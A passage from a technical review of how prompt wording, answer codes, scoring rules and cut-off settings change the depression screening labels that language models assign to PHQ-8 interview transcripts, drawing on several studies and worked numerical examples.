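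### When the prompt already describes the symptoms

The clearest evidence that reasoning can help comes from Kebe and colleagues. In their 541 interviews, trained raters asked patients about the ten items of the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS) and scored each from 0 to 6. The 2025 version of the study covered 236 interviews and didn't compare reasoning models with standard ones. The 2026 version tested the standard and reasoning variants of Qwen 3 Next 80B, removing parts of the prompt in turn. The table shows how far the model's item scores were from the rater's on average.

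| Symptom definitions in the prompt | Rated examples in the prompt | Standard variant | Reasoning variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| No | Yes | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Yes | No | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| No | No | 1.15 | 0.97 |

Reasoning reduced the error by 0.18 points when the prompt had neither definitions nor examples, and made little difference otherwise. The definitions state what a 2 or a 4 means for each symptom. Without them, the model has to work out the scale itself, and reasoning seems to help with that. The order of rating and reasoning is also clearer here than in the other studies. The required reply put the rating before its explanation, so in the standard variant the model had to choose a number before writing any reasoning.

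It still doesn't fully separate better judgement from a moved cut-off, because reasoning could have reduced the average error by shifting everyone's scores without improving the ranking. With the full prompt, the two variants also identified patients with a total of 20 or more about equally well, with F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.88 when the team added up the item scores.

Reasoning may also help less with these interviews because the raters asked about every symptom and the model received only the relevant part of the conversation for each item. The *Dep-LLM* argument concerns clues scattered through a long interview, and Ellie's interviews and those of Zhu and colleagues are closer to that case. Reasoning might help more there, although there is no sign of this in the results for Llama 3 8B or in the PTSD study.

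The screening studies give stronger evidence that reasoning changes a model's cut-off than that it improves the model's judgement. The most direct evidence comes from Llama 3 8B, a small, old model that could hardly do the task in either format. A capable current model could well benefit more from reasoning.

### One word from a reasoning model

For a reasoning model, the instruction "Answer only yes or no" usually restricts only the final reply. The model can still write hundreds of words of reasoning first, often hidden from the user, while a standard model given the same instruction answers without any. A study that compares the two kinds of model on a one-word prompt is therefore also comparing answers given with and without reasoning.

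Lin avoided this by leaving the reasoning section empty for the DeepSeek model and using a low reasoning setting for gpt-oss-20b. These settings make the configurations easier to compare, but the results don't show how those models behave in normal use. A search found no study that gave a reasoning model the same screening interviews both with a one-word rule and with a free reply.

Tests on other tasks suggest that the answers a model is allowed to give still affect its choice after it has reasoned. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave models true/false logic questions with and without "Unknown" as a third answer. In one comparison, adding "Unknown" reduced accuracy from 79.4% to 59.5%. The written reasoning changed much less. A separate program that read only the reasoning failed to recover the right answer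 34.4% of the time without the option and 37.0% with it. Many models had apparently worked out the answer but then chosen "Unknown".

### Adding an "uncertain" option

Some interviews contain too little evidence to support a label, and an "uncertain" option lets a model say so, but the model may also choose it for other reasons. Across three recent models in Ling and colleagues' study, adding "Unknown" to true/false questions led to abstention on 34.5% of them and lowered accuracy by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had a similar effect, so the models seem to have used any third option to avoid answering true or false.

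The models abstained more on questions they were more likely to get wrong, but also on many they could answer correctly. When the team removed the option to abstain and asked the abstained questions again, the models got about 66% right, compared with 79% over all the questions and the 50% expected from guessing.

The same change had little effect on four-option questions, including medical exam questions, and the models chose "Unknown" for at most 2.5% of the medical questions. A yes/no screening prompt has the form of a true/false question but needs the kind of knowledge that medical questions test, so it's hard to predict which result would apply to it.

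The wording of the option to abstain may matter as well. *CLEAR* (2026), a study of medical questions, reports that GPT-5.2 abstained in over 50% of clinical cases with no correct option when this option was "NA", but in only 25% when it was "I don't know". Ling and colleagues found no significant difference between "Unknown", "Indeterminate" and "I don't know". The tasks differ in an important way, because abstaining was the right response in those clinical cases but the wrong one in the logic questions. Reasoning did not solve the problem in the clinical cases either. Where it increased abstention, it typically raised the rate only to what random choice would give.

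A developer also has to decide what "uncertain" means. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) distinguishes an instruction to abstain when unsure from one to abstain when none of the choices is correct. Screening needs a similar distinction, because a single "uncertain" label would cover two different cases. An interview that never touches on mood or sleep calls for more questions, while one with strong evidence on both sides calls for a clinician's judgement.

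Abstaining can also leave out the people screening is meant to find. Lin tested a group of configurations that gave a label only when at least 80% of the configurations agreed, after adjusting each one's cut-off using 40 labelled participants. This raised the accuracy of the majority label from 78% to 86% on the participants who still received a label. But it set aside 21 of the 45 people who were positive on the questionnaire, compared with 22 of the 104 who were negative. The higher accuracy would be of little use to a clinic that couldn't assess the people set aside, because they would include nearly half of the positives.

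## Digits, letters and totals as answer codes

A screening prompt also has to tell the model how to write its rating. "Several days" can be the digit 1, the letter B or, if the list runs the other way, the letter C. Unlike a rule about undiscussed symptoms, this choice has no clinical meaning and should not affect the labels, but Lin found that it changed many of them. The table shows the median percentage of people whose label changed when two configurations differed in only one choice, with the interquartile range in brackets.

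| Choice changed | 189 original interviews | 86 newer interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in reverse order | 20% (7–55%) | 26% (6–49%) |
| Letters instead of digits | 13% (5–25%) | 12% (5–22%) |
| One overall total instead of eight ratings | 24% (10–49%) | 21% (10–35%) |
| Most likely answer instead of the weighted average | 4% (1–8%) | 3% (1–8%) |

### Why the letter itself matters

The early evidence comes from exam questions. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested Llama 30B on 1,000 questions, with A, B, C and D each the correct answer to 250. The model chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. On the full test, moving every correct answer to A raised its accuracy from 53% to 68%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41%.

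The model could have favoured the letter A or whichever option came first. The team tested this by shuffling the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C, and then by removing them. In GPT-3.5, shuffling barely reduced the unevenness in accuracy between the four options (from 5.5 to 5.1 points), but removing the letters cut it to 1.0. The letters were therefore the main cause in that model, although some other models also favoured certain positions.

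Zheng and colleagues treat the probability of a letter as a product of two things:

probability of a letter ∝ preference for the letter × probability of the answer it stands for

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without any letter preference would give a symptom a 40% probability of "not at all", 30% of "several days", 20% of "more than half the days" and 10% of "nearly every day". Now add a preference that weights A, B, C and D by 4, 3, 2 and 1. Multiplying and rescaling to 100% gives these ratings:

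| | Not at all | Several days | More than half the days | Nearly every day | Average score | Eight such symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No letter preference | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| A means "not at all" | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0.67 | 5.3 |
| A means "nearly every day" | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 12.0 |

Switching from one set of letters to the other changes the person's screening result from negative to positive, even though the model interprets the interview the same way both times.

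People show a similar effect in surveys, tending to pick options near the top of a written list. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, reversed the order of the answers to 271 opinion questions and gave both versions to nine models. The reversal shifted Llama 2 13B's answers by an average of 46 percentage points. The chat version, which had further training on human feedback, shifted 9 points in the opposite direction, and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed no significant shift. A correction for order effects that worked for one of these models would therefore have made another's answers less accurate.

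### What newer models do

Recent models are less affected on exam questions, but the effect hasn't disappeared. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D. When the models answered directly, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst letter was 15.3 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Some large models still had sizeable gaps, such as 8.1 points for DeepSeek-V4. Adding "Let's think step by step" brought every model's gap to about 5 points or less in English, but GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese. Extended reasoning nearly removed the gap in DeepSeek-V3.2.

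Exam questions probably understate the problem for screening, because a strong model often gives one answer a much higher probability than the others. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 versions of open models, moving each question's options through every position. Answers changed mostly where the model's top two options had been close in probability. The top options are likely to be this close when an interview barely covers a symptom.

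The order of the options can also affect a model's answers. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports an effect of option order in 20 of 90 comparisons on recent models, mostly in GPT-5 mini, but no effect of which letter stood for which verdict. With a yes/no format, some current models strongly favour "yes" and others "no", whatever the question, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026).

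Questionnaire studies are closer to screening than exam studies are, because they use answers on a scale, with no single correct one. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, had 13 open models complete personality questionnaires with five sets of answer codes: 1 to 5, I to V, A to E, a to e, and x1 to x5. They also paraphrased the task instruction, the questions and the description of the person. In most models, changing the codes or the task instruction shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the questions or the description of the person.

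Lin's results fit this pattern. The answer format, together with its different effects on different models, accounted for about 22% of the variance in the summed symptom scores. The five wordings, counted the same way, accounted for 12%, even though three of them changed the assessment policy.

The evidence on reversing a rating scale is mixed. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the scale shifted average answers by about 0.20 of its length in a small Phi-3 model, which seemed to favour later options. On a PHQ-8 item, that would be 0.6 points, or 4.8 points over all eight items if they moved the same way. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that switching whether a high number meant agreement or disagreement generally made no significant difference. But that study measured how closely models matched the spread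 of human opinions, so shifts on individual questions could have cancelled out.

### Reversing the letters in a screening prompt

In Lin's standard letter format, A stood for "not at all" and D for "nearly every day". When the two were swapped, the share of interviews flagged changed by 21 percentage points in the median model and by 85 in the most affected one. In the newer interviews, the median change was 24 points.

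Reversing the list changes two things, because "nearly every day" becomes both A and the first option. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models favoured a letter or a position. Keeping the list in its usual order but labelling it D, C, B, A would separate the two effects. The distinction matters little to a developer, since either preference makes the label depend on something other than the interview.

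Letters also made the models worse at ranking people. For summed symptom scores, the median AUC was 0.78 with digits, 0.71 with letters and 0.66 with reversed letters. A preference that raised everyone's total equally would not have changed the AUC, so the codes must have affected some people's scores more than others'.

Letters may have lowered the AUC because the model had to map each one to its meaning. The digits 0 to 3 are the questionnaire's own scores, and models have probably seen them with those meanings in their training text. If the model sometimes treated A as the mild end of the scale despite the instruction, reversing the letters would give some people with severe symptoms low scores and lower the AUC further. Lin's data don't test this explanation directly, but they give a clear reason to use digits.

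If a prompt has to use letters, a team can run both orders and combine the results. In the invented example, averaging the totals of 5.3 and 12.0 gives 8.7, much closer to the 8.0 the model would have given without a letter preference. The team can instead estimate the preference from a small sample and divide it out. Ok and colleagues compared versions of both methods on exam questions. Multiplying the probabilities from each order and its reverse cut the number of questions whose answer depended on the order by about a third. Dividing out the preference barely reduced that number, though it made the changed answers less concentrated on particular letters. Some of the answers that stopped changing were wrong.

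### Turning the model's answer into a number

Software can read a rating in three ways. It can search the model's generated reply for a digit, take the permitted digit with the highest probability, or calculate an expected value from the probabilities of all the permitted digits. The expected value is the weighted average in the tables above, which is the sum of *k* × *p*<sub>k</sub>, where *p*<sub>k</sub> is the probability of the digit *k*.

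Take the symptom from the example without a letter preference, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 for the digits 0 to 3. The most likely digit is 0, so the second method gives a score of 0. The expected value is

(0 × 0.40) + (1 × 0.30) + (2 × 0.20) + (3 × 0.10) = 1.0

The first score ignores the model's 60% probability that the symptom was present on at least several days. Over eight such symptoms, the first score totals 0 and the expected value totals 8, both below the cut-off of 10. If the model instead gave a 100% probability that one of the eight symptoms was present nearly every day, the totals would be 3 and 10, and only the expected value would give a positive label.

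Expected values can also mislead, because they pull uncertain ratings towards the middle of the scale, and the middle of the PHQ-8 is above its cut-off. A model that gave each digit a probability of 25%, regardless of the interview, would score 1.5 on every symptom and 12 in total, so everyone would screen positive.

Switching between these two rules changed a median of only 4% of labels in Lin's study, likely because models often assign nearly all the probability to one answer, so the average falls close to it. *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) describes this problem in models that graded summaries from A to E. The study raised the temperature to 10 to spread out the probabilities before averaging.

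Outside screening, the expected value usually works better than the most likely score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four models score pairs of replies to see which reply each model preferred. The expected value was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, partly because it produced fewer ties. On a scale from 1 to 9, the most likely score was the same for both replies in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B. Ties matter less for a screening label, which depends only on whether the total reaches the cut-off.

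Wang and colleagues also found that written reasoning concentrated the probabilities on fewer scores, so the two rules gave more similar results. For GPT-4o, the typical spread on one test fell from 10% of the scale to 4%. Expected values are therefore likely to help less when the prompt asks for reasoning.

Even at temperature 0, the text a model generates can differ from its most likely answer option. A model may have one token for "1" and another for "1" with a space before it. Suppose each has a probability of 25%, while the only token for "0" has 40%. A program that generates text will write "0", because that is the most likely single token. Lin's program adds the probabilities of the two "1" tokens, gets 50% and records a 1.

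### Eight ratings or one total

A model can rate the eight PHQ-8 symptoms separately, with software adding up the scores, or it can estimate the total directly. For the direct estimate, Lin prompted the model for the participant's PHQ-8 score from 0 to 24, "considering all eight PHQ-8 problems together".

Switching between sums and direct estimates of the questionnaire totals changed a median of 24% of labels in the original interviews, more than any other choice in the first table. Yet with digits as answer codes, both methods had a median AUC of 0.78. They differed mainly in how high their scores were. The sums overestimated the questionnaire totals by more than the direct estimates did in 8 of the 11 models in the original interviews, and also in 8 in the newer ones.

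Small probabilities on the digits above 0 may help explain the higher sums. If a model gives an absent symptom probabilities of 70%, 20%, 7% and 3% for the digits 0 to 3, the expected value is 0.43. Eight absent symptoms would then add up to 3.4 points, whereas a model asked for the total might answer 0. Scoring each symptom by its most likely digit would also give a sum of 0, so comparing sums with direct totals under both scoring rules would test this idea.

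A third option is to ask for all the ratings in one reply. Lin asked about each symptom separately, and *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) suggests that this choice can affect the total. O'Malley told four OpenAI models to answer the PHQ-9 as a random member of the public, either one question at a time or all together. Average totals were lower when the questions came together, falling from 17.5 to 5.6 for GPT-4o mini and from 13.5 to 11.2 for o1.

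O'Malley suggests that the models recognised the questionnaire and gave more socially desirable answers, but acknowledges that the design can't rule out other explanations. One is that a model with no information picks answers near the middle of the scale. Nine answers averaging 1.5 would total 13.5, the score both GPT-4o and o1 got when they saw one question at a time. But their answers to an alcohol questionnaire don't fit this explanation. None of the models had an interview to read, so the effect could be much smaller in screening.

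A direct total is also harder to score because many models split "12" into two tokens, "1" and then "2", so a program that looks only at the first token can't distinguish a total of 1 from a total of 12. To get the probability of a total of 1, the program must multiply the probability of "1" by the probability that the number ends there. Lin's code skipped this step for some numbers, but correctly rescoring a sample of totals changed them by at most 0.008 points and changed no labels.

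### Pre-filled replies and valid options

A model asked for a digit may begin its reply with "Based on the interview" instead, so Lin's program wrote the first word of each reply itself, using "Answer:" for a symptom and "Score:" for a total.

The combined probability of the permitted answers measures how well the model follows the format. Its median was at least 99% for nine of Lin's 11 models, 91% for gpt-oss-20b and 89% for Llama 3.2 1B. Rescaling the probabilities to total 100% therefore made little difference in most models. These figures apply only after the pre-filled cue, so they don't show how often the models would have refused or written something else without it.

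A model can also follow the answer format and still be useless for screening. Llama 3.2 3B assigned nearly all its probability to permitted answers, but its median specificity was 4%, so it flagged almost everyone whose questionnaire was negative.

Studies that have models answer in generated text must handle invalid replies. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) asked models for a number on a rating scale and extracted every valid number from the reply. Models not trained to follow instructions gave many more invalid replies than models that were, and some listed several options instead of choosing one. A program that took the first number would record such a list as a rating.

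### Scores from 0 to 10 in a single token

Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, used a stricter version of the digit format on the DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC interviews. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of 23 separate questions about each person, covering the PHQ-8 symptoms, language patterns and distorted thinking. Each answer was a score from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Extremely"), and the software stopped the model after one token. This works in Llama 3.1 because "10" is a single token. In a model that splits numbers into digits, the highest score would be cut off to 1.

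The team predicted the PHQ-8 total with a linear regression that gave each question a weight, rather than adding up the scores. They fitted the regression on 140 labelled interviews, and the table shows its average error on other interviews.

| Questions | 46 DAIC-WOZ interviews | 86 E-DAIC interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 23 separate questions | 2.91 points | 2.86 points |
| One question about overall severity | 3.51 points | 3.87 points |

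With only the eight symptom questions, the error on the DAIC-WOZ interviews was 2.97, so most of the gain there came from asking about symptoms separately. Lin's AUCs were equal for sums and direct totals, possibly because a plain sum weights all symptoms equally, whereas the regression could give more weight to the more informative ones. A single score from 0 to 10 also allows only 11 different predictions.

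The regression also corrects for a model that scores everyone too high. If Llama had added 2 points to every answer, the fitted formula would have subtracted them. The low errors therefore don't show that the raw scores were at the right level, and a clinic without labelled interviews couldn't make this correction.

On the question about self-focused language, the model answered 8 for 137 of the 140 people, so those scores held almost no information for the regression to use. Lee and colleagues suggest refining the prompt or adding example interviews with scores. They didn't test the questionnaire's own 0 to 3 scale, so it's unclear whether the wider range helped. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that grade text, found that the best range of scores varied with the model and the dataset.

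## Whether a new prompt flags more people or different people

A new prompt can change labels in two ways. It can raise or lower everyone's score, so that more or fewer people reach the cut-off, or it can change who scores above whom. Suppose one person scores 12 with the old prompt and another scores 8, and the cut-off is 10. If the new prompt adds 5 points to both scores, both people screen positive, but moving the cut-off to 15 restores the old labels. If the new prompt instead gives the first person 8 and the second 12, one person is still flagged, but the second person gets the follow-up instead of the first. Moving the cut-off can't restore the old labels in this case, because the second person now scores higher than the first.

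### Two prompts with the same accuracy

*GPT-4 on Clinic Depression Assessment* (Lorenzoni, Velmovitsky and colleagues, 2025) compares three prompts on the DAIC-WOZ interviews. The simple prompt asked only whether the person was "depressed" or "not depressed". The second added four correctly labelled example interviews, two depressed and two not depressed. The third kept the examples, added clinical context and asked for the perspective of an expert in psychopathology. The team ran all three at the default temperature, then the third again at five lower temperatures. They published the counts behind each result, so readers can also calculate the share flagged and the specificity.

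| Prompt | Temperature | Flagged | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Default | 11 of 188 | 70.7% | 10.7% | 96.2% |
| Examples | Default | 84 of 183 | 70.5% | 77.8% | 67.4% |
| Examples and clinical detail | Default | 62 of 182 | 69.2% | 55.6% | 75.0% |
| Examples and clinical detail | 0 | 77 of 184 | 72.3% | 74.1% | 71.5% |
| Examples and clinical detail | 0.1 | 81 of 184 | 73.4% | 79.6% | 70.8% |
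| Examples and clinical detail | 0.2 | 86 of 184 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 67.7% |
| Examples and clinical detail | 0.3 | 75 of 184 | 67.9% | 64.8% | 69.2% |
| Examples and clinical detail | 0.5 | 82 of 184 | 68.5% | 72.2% | 66.9% |

The second prompt flagged nearly eight times as many people as the first, with almost the same accuracy. It flagged 42 of the people with depression instead of 6, but false positives also rose from 5 to 42, which offset the gain. Neither accuracy is impressive, since labelling everyone "not depressed" would have scored 70.2% on the first set of interviews and 70.5% on the second.

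Did the examples help GPT-4 recognise depression, or only make it readier to answer "depressed"? Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, separates the two. It treats a judge as someone who weighs the evidence in each case and answers "yes" when it passes a threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, give the standard formulas:

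*d*′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-positive rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false-positive rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d*′ means that the judge separates the two groups better. A lower *c*, the criterion, means that the judge answers "yes" more readily.

*d*′ rose from 0.53 with the simple prompt to 1.22 with the examples, and *c* fell from 1.51 to −0.16. If the examples had only lowered the criterion, without changing *d*′, the same increase in false positives would have raised sensitivity to about 53%. Sensitivity reached 78%, so the examples may also have helped the model tell the groups apart. The rise in *d*′ is less certain than the drop in *c*, because the simple prompt found only six people with depression. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the drop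 in *c* is about nine times its standard error, and the rise in *d*′ is less than twice its standard error.

Prompts seem to have a similar effect in other tasks. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that changing the system prompt affected how readily 13 models refused requests much more than it affected how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones. Balanced accuracy can also hide differences in how readily models give a particular answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, reported balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 for two models deciding when to use a software tool, although one rarely used it and the other used it in most cases.

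Four labelled interviews give the model a lot of new information, so the jump from 11 people to 84 doesn't measure the effect of prompt wording alone. Half of the examples were of people with depression, compared with about 30% of the dataset, and the model may have taken this as a hint about the base rate. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested how models use stated base rates when judging whether a human or an AI wrote a text. Most of the models with assistant training shifted their answers by more than the stated rate justified. Lorenzoni and colleagues' prompt didn't state a rate, so the base rate is only a possible explanation for some of the extra flags. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a current model might find more than 6 of 56 people without any examples.

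### Why single runs can't rank these prompts

At the default temperature, adding the expert perspective and the clinical detail seemed to do harm, as sensitivity fell from 77.8% to 55.6%. But at temperature 0, the same detailed prompt had a sensitivity of 74.1% and a *d*′ of 1.21, almost the same as the *d*′ of the prompt with examples alone. Each run of the detailed prompt included 54 people with depression, and it found 30 of them at the default temperature and 40 at temperature 0. A team that had tried only the default temperature would have rejected the extra detail, perhaps for no good reason.

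The team never ran the prompt with examples alone at temperature 0, so there is no fair comparison at that setting. They had also improved their software between the two sets of runs, which may account for some of the difference. They report that results varied even between runs with identical settings. They recommend averaging over several runs, but the table has one run per row.

Lorenzoni and colleagues conclude that temperatures from 0 to 0.2 work best, but the evidence is thin. Sensitivity falls from 81.5% at 0.2 to 64.8% at 0.3, then rises to 72.2% at 0.5, which looks more like noise than a trend. Still, the five rows can't be treated as repeats of the same measurement, because temperature can have a real effect. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found across 168,000 factual judgements that temperature changed both the criterion of three models and their ability to separate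 right answers from wrong ones.

The rows for 0 and 0.3 also show that labels can change while the total stays almost the same. GPT-4 flagged 77 people at one setting and 75 at the other, but correct flags fell from 40 to 35 and false flags rose from 37 to 40. This means at least five people with depression lost a positive label and at least three people without it gained one, so at least eight labels changed.

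### Splitting the disagreement in two

The same arithmetic works for any two configurations, A and B. Some people get a positive label only from A, and others only from B. Adding the two groups gives the total disagreement, and subtracting one from the other gives the difference in the number flagged. The total is therefore the difference plus twice the smaller group. Lin writes this as

P(A ≠ B) = |*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>| + 2 × min{P(A=1, B=0), P(A=0, B=1)}

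where *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the shares flagged, 1 is a positive label and 0 a negative one. The first term is the least disagreement possible when two configurations flag different numbers of people. The second is the extra disagreement from flagging different people. Here are three invented cases with 100 people:

| A flags | B flags | Only A | Only B | Total disagreement | Due to different numbers | Extra |
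|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 60 | 5 | 25 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

In the first case, B flags everyone A does and adds 20 more.

The formula also puts limits on Lorenzoni and colleagues' first two prompts, even though the paper doesn't show which individuals each one flagged. The simple prompt flagged 5.9% of people and the prompt with examples flagged 45.9%, so at least 40% of labels differ. If the two lists had nobody in common, the figure would be 52%. (These are approximate, since the two runs didn't cover exactly the same interviews.)

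Lin's configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70 disagreed 40% of the time on average. Of that, 38 percentage points came from flagging different numbers of people, and only 2.3 came from disagreement about which people to flag. The lenient configurations flagged nearly everyone the strict ones did, plus others. The split was almost the same in the 86 newer interviews, where disagreement about which people to flag accounted for 2.1 points.

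The split doesn't show that the configurations mostly agreed about who was more depressed. When one configuration flags very few people and the other flags nearly everyone, the second term has little room to grow, however different their rankings are. Suppose A flags 10% of people and B flags 90%, and their rankings are unrelated. By chance, 1% of people would get a positive label only from A and 81% only from B. Of the 82% total disagreement, 80 points come from B flagging more people, and the second term is the other 2.

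### How the offset sets the number flagged

A configuration's offset is the average amount by which its scores exceed the questionnaire scores. Lin plotted the share of people flagged against the offset for all 880 configurations and fitted an S-shaped curve, which explained 91% of the variance. The curve explained 90% when applied unchanged to the newer interviews.

Near the middle of the curve, each extra point of offset adds about 13 flagged people per 100. On that curve, a configuration that flags half of all people would flag about 74% if its scores were 2 points higher, and about 90% if they were 4 points higher. A wording that raises each of the eight symptom ratings by a quarter of a point could therefore increase the share flagged from 50% to about 74%.

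Lin notes that the relation between the offset and the share flagged is partly built in, because both summarise the same scores. The result is still useful because it shows that little else mattered. In particular, a good AUC was a poor guide to how many people would be flagged. Among configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70, pairs whose AUCs were within 0.02 of each other still differed by a median of 28 percentage points in the share flagged.

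In one such pair, typical configurations of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. If a clinic screened 100 people, 30 of whom were positive on the questionnaire, the Qwen configuration would flag 24 people, 8 of them false positives, and miss 14 of the 30. The Mistral configuration would flag 80 people, 51 of them false positives, and miss one.

### When every configuration flags the same number

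When each configuration selected its 57 highest-scoring people, as in the earlier comparison of wordings, two configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70 still differed on 18% of people, or 20% in the newer interviews. Two random selections of 57 would differ on 42%, so the rankings had a lot in common. But 18% of 189 people is about 34, so each list had about 17 people who weren't on the other. Switching configurations would replace about 30% of the people selected.

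The overlap is smaller when a service has fewer appointments to offer. Two configurations that each selected only the top tenth gave different results for just 9% of all people, but a service that switched from one to the other would replace 46% of the people it selected.

These comparisons include changes of model as well as prompt. The next table shows the effect of changing one choice at a time within a model, and adds equal-number results to the earlier figures for the cut-off of 10.

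| Choice changed | Labels changed at the cut-off of 10 | Labels changed with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One overall total instead of eight ratings | 24% | 15% |
| Letters in reverse order | 20% | 21% |
| Letters instead of digits | 13% | 15% |
| Full dialogue instead of the participant's speech | 11% | 17% |

Asking for one overall total mainly changes how many people are flagged, as does the rule about undiscussed symptoms, which went from 21% to 14%. Reversing the letters changes just as many labels when the number of people flagged is held equal, so a new cut-off wouldn't undo its effect. Adding Ellie's lines changes more labels under that condition than at the usual cut-off. This can happen because a configuration that flags almost everyone at the usual cut-off has few labels left to change, whereas selecting 57 people puts the cut-off where many scores are close together. The two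 columns also cover slightly different sets of configurations, because the second includes only scores based on weighted averages.

Shifting the scores and changing the ranking also affect different people. The next table shows the average chance that two configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70 disagree about a person, by questionnaire total.

| PHQ-8 total | People | At the cut-off of 10 | With equal numbers |
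|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 86 | 44% | 9% |
| 5–9 | 46 | 43% | 25% |
| 10–14 | 30 | 40% | 27% |
| 15–24 | 27 | 33% | 25% |

At the usual cut-off, almost half of all disagreement is about people with few or no symptoms, because lenient configurations flag so many of them. Most of this disagreement disappears when the configurations flag the same number of people. The remaining disagreement is mostly about people who reported at least some symptoms. There is still a one-in-four chance of disagreement about those with the highest scores, for whom a wrong label matters most.

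Configurations can also agree with each other and still be wrong. A configuration disagreed with the questionnaire on 24% of people when both flagged the same number, which is more than it disagreed with another configuration. Many configurations must therefore share some errors, which comparing prompts with each other would never reveal.

### Resetting the cut-off with 40 questionnaires

If the main problem is the offset, a clinic could fix much of it by asking some patients to fill in the questionnaire and then choosing a new cut-off for its own configuration. Lin tested this on 200 random splits of the 189 participants. In each split, Lin used 40 participants to select the configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70 and reset each one's cut-off, then tested the new cut-offs on the other 149. Lin added this exploratory analysis after the main results were known.

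The simplest of the five methods picks the cut-off that flags the same number of the 40 people as their questionnaires do. It raised average accuracy from 61% to 75% and reduced disagreement between configurations from 40% to 20%. In the newer interviews, accuracy rose from 59% to 75% and disagreement fell from 40% to 21%.

The improvement is real but smaller than it sounds. About 70% of the participants were negative on the questionnaire, so labelling nobody positive would be 70% accurate, and every configuration would agree. Both measures therefore reward strictness, and some of the methods improved them by missing more people:

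| How the cut-off is set | Disagreement | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Missed per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it at 10 | 40% | 61% | 83% | 5 |
| Subtract the average offset | 18% | 75% | 39% | 18 |
| Predict the PHQ-8 total by linear regression | 16% | 75% | 42% | 17 |
| Predict a positive screen by logistic regression | 17% | 75% | 45% | 17 |
| Match the number flagged | 20% | 75% | 56% | 13 |
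| Keep at least 80% of the known positives | 27% | 68% | 78% | 7 |

The last column assumes that 30 of the 100 people are positive on the questionnaire. Sensitivity is the median across configurations, so these counts are approximate.

Linear regression gave the lowest disagreement but missed more than half of the people it should have flagged, probably because regression pulls uncertain predictions towards the average. If a model's score is only a rough guide, the best prediction for someone with a fairly high score might be a total of 9, just short of the cut-off. The last method has much higher sensitivity, but its accuracy is 68%, lower than if it had flagged nobody. Which row is best for a clinic depends on how many false positives it would accept to avoid one missed case.

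Adding more questionnaires hardly reduced disagreement. With the method that matches the number flagged, disagreement was 22% with 20 labelled people and 20% with 80. This is close to the 18% found when every configuration selected equal numbers, because a new cut-off changes how far down the list the positive labels go but not the order of the list.

A small sample can also produce a poor cut-off by chance. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, drew 1,000 samples of 100 people from a pool of 44,503 and found the best PHQ-9 cut-off in each. These cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21, while the best cut-off in the full pool was 8. On average, sensitivity in the samples was 6.4 percentage points higher than at the cut-off of 8 in the full pool. With 1,000 people per sample, the cut-offs ranged from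 5 to 11 and the overestimate fell to 1.8 percentage points.

Levis and colleagues chose each cut-off by maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which may be less stable than matching the number flagged. Their samples of 100 contained only about ten people with major depression, while Lin's 40 would include about 12 positive screens. Lin avoided the inflated sensitivity by testing on other participants, but a clinic's estimate would be inflated if it measured accuracy on the same 40 people it had used to set the cut-off.

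A clinic that makes only one draw could still get an unlucky one. After matching, the share flagged by a typical configuration was off by a median of 7 percentage points, but the error ranged from 3 to 19 points in the middle 95% of draws. If the clinic only wants to know how common positive screens are, the model's labels don't help. The 40 questionnaires alone gave a 95% interval 25 points wide, compared with 27 points when Lin combined them with the labels.

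### Using the cut-off somewhere else

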